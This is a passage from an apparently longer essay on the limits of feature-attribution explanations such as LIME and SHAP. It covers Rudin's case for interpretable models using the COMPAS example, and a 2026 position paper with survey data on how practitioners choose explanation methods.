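"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats LIME as an approximate gradient and suggests that similar results would hold for methods that average gradients over a small neighbourhood. This description fits a repaired LIME better than the default version.

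An explanation can be correct and still be uninformative in the sense used here. SHAP is uninformative even for models that sum one deep tree per feature, although it recovers each feature's contribution exactly, because one explanation reveals almost nothing about the model's outputs for other rows. The positive results are also modest, because any reduction in flexibility counts as informative, however small.

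Günther and colleagues suggest adding a guarantee to the explanation. The developer would report the gradient, a radius around the row, and a limit on how fast the gradient can change within that radius. For model B, the developer would report a slope of −0.01 that stays constant for 5 thousand in either direction, and the applicant could conclude that earning 5 thousand more would lower the score by 0.05. Without the guarantee, the applicant could not tell from the slope how a raise of any particular size would change the score. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations without such additions are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

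A repaired LIME would therefore need a stated neighbourhood, evidence that its coefficients hold throughout that neighbourhood, and enough copies within it for a stable ranking. It would also need to clearly outperform random attributions on questions about changes the size of that neighbourhood. None of the repairs discussed earlier has met all of these conditions. Dhurandhar and colleagues measured agreement between explanations of neighbouring rows, which is a partial check, but a finite number of rows can't rule out a sudden change between them.

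### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. Rudin reasons that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself and the black box would be unnecessary. Rudin also claims that readable models are often just as accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features.

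The main example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced an equally accurate model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes. Having fewer entries also reduces the chance of clerical errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error.

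Journalists at ProPublica tried to explain COMPAS by fitting a linear model to its scores. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can predict a model's outputs well and still use different features. LIME is less prone to this error because it changes each feature separately and records the model's output.

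The first claim is also weaker against local explanations than against a surrogate for the whole model. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost every row, so a local surrogate can be perfectly faithful there without replacing the network. But, again, the user doesn't know how large that region is.

The second claim has to be shown case by case. To replace a lender's model, someone would have to build a readable model for the same data and show that it is as accurate on new applicants. Rudin, who has worked on criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, reports never having found a high-stakes application that required a black box. In one project, on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and clean up the data brought significant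 improvements. This evidence is useful, but it comes mostly from tabular data, and language models have no known readable equivalent.

Even someone reading a simple, readable linear model could mistake the weight of a suppressor variable for evidence about the outcome, an error that Haufe and colleagues warn about.

### Defining the question first

Rudin and two of the three researchers behind the "no free lunch" theorem also helped write *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which makes a more general proposal. It argues that researchers have worked in the wrong order by inventing explanation methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. One of its examples is LIME's neighbourhood, which users have to choose even though nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation it is supposed to control.

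Researchers used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11 percent included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22.

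They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method for ease of implementation or documentation | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method for its rigorous research backing | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Found it unclear how to set the method's parameters | 26.5% |

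About three quarters nevertheless said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues are cautious about this, partly because people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and because earlier research found users who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Deep learning also advanced through trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it, but researchers could clearly measure progress by the accuracy of its predictions. The conflicting scores in XAI-Bench and in the test with zeros and noise suggest that explanation methods lack such a clear measure.

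The two theorems also support starting with a well-defined question. One query to the model can settle whether a raise of 5 thousand would help an applicant, but the answer to "how important is income?" depends on the neighbourhood and baseline. Many users, however, want an explanation because they don't yet know what to ask. A developer looking for an unexpected flaw can't list every feature that might be causing it. LIME's list of newsgroup header words was useful in 2016 because it pointed to a problem that nobody had specified. Advocates of starting with the question would have to show that well-defined questions can cover such exploration, and that people using a method designed for their question find more faults or make better decisions than people using LIME's default output.
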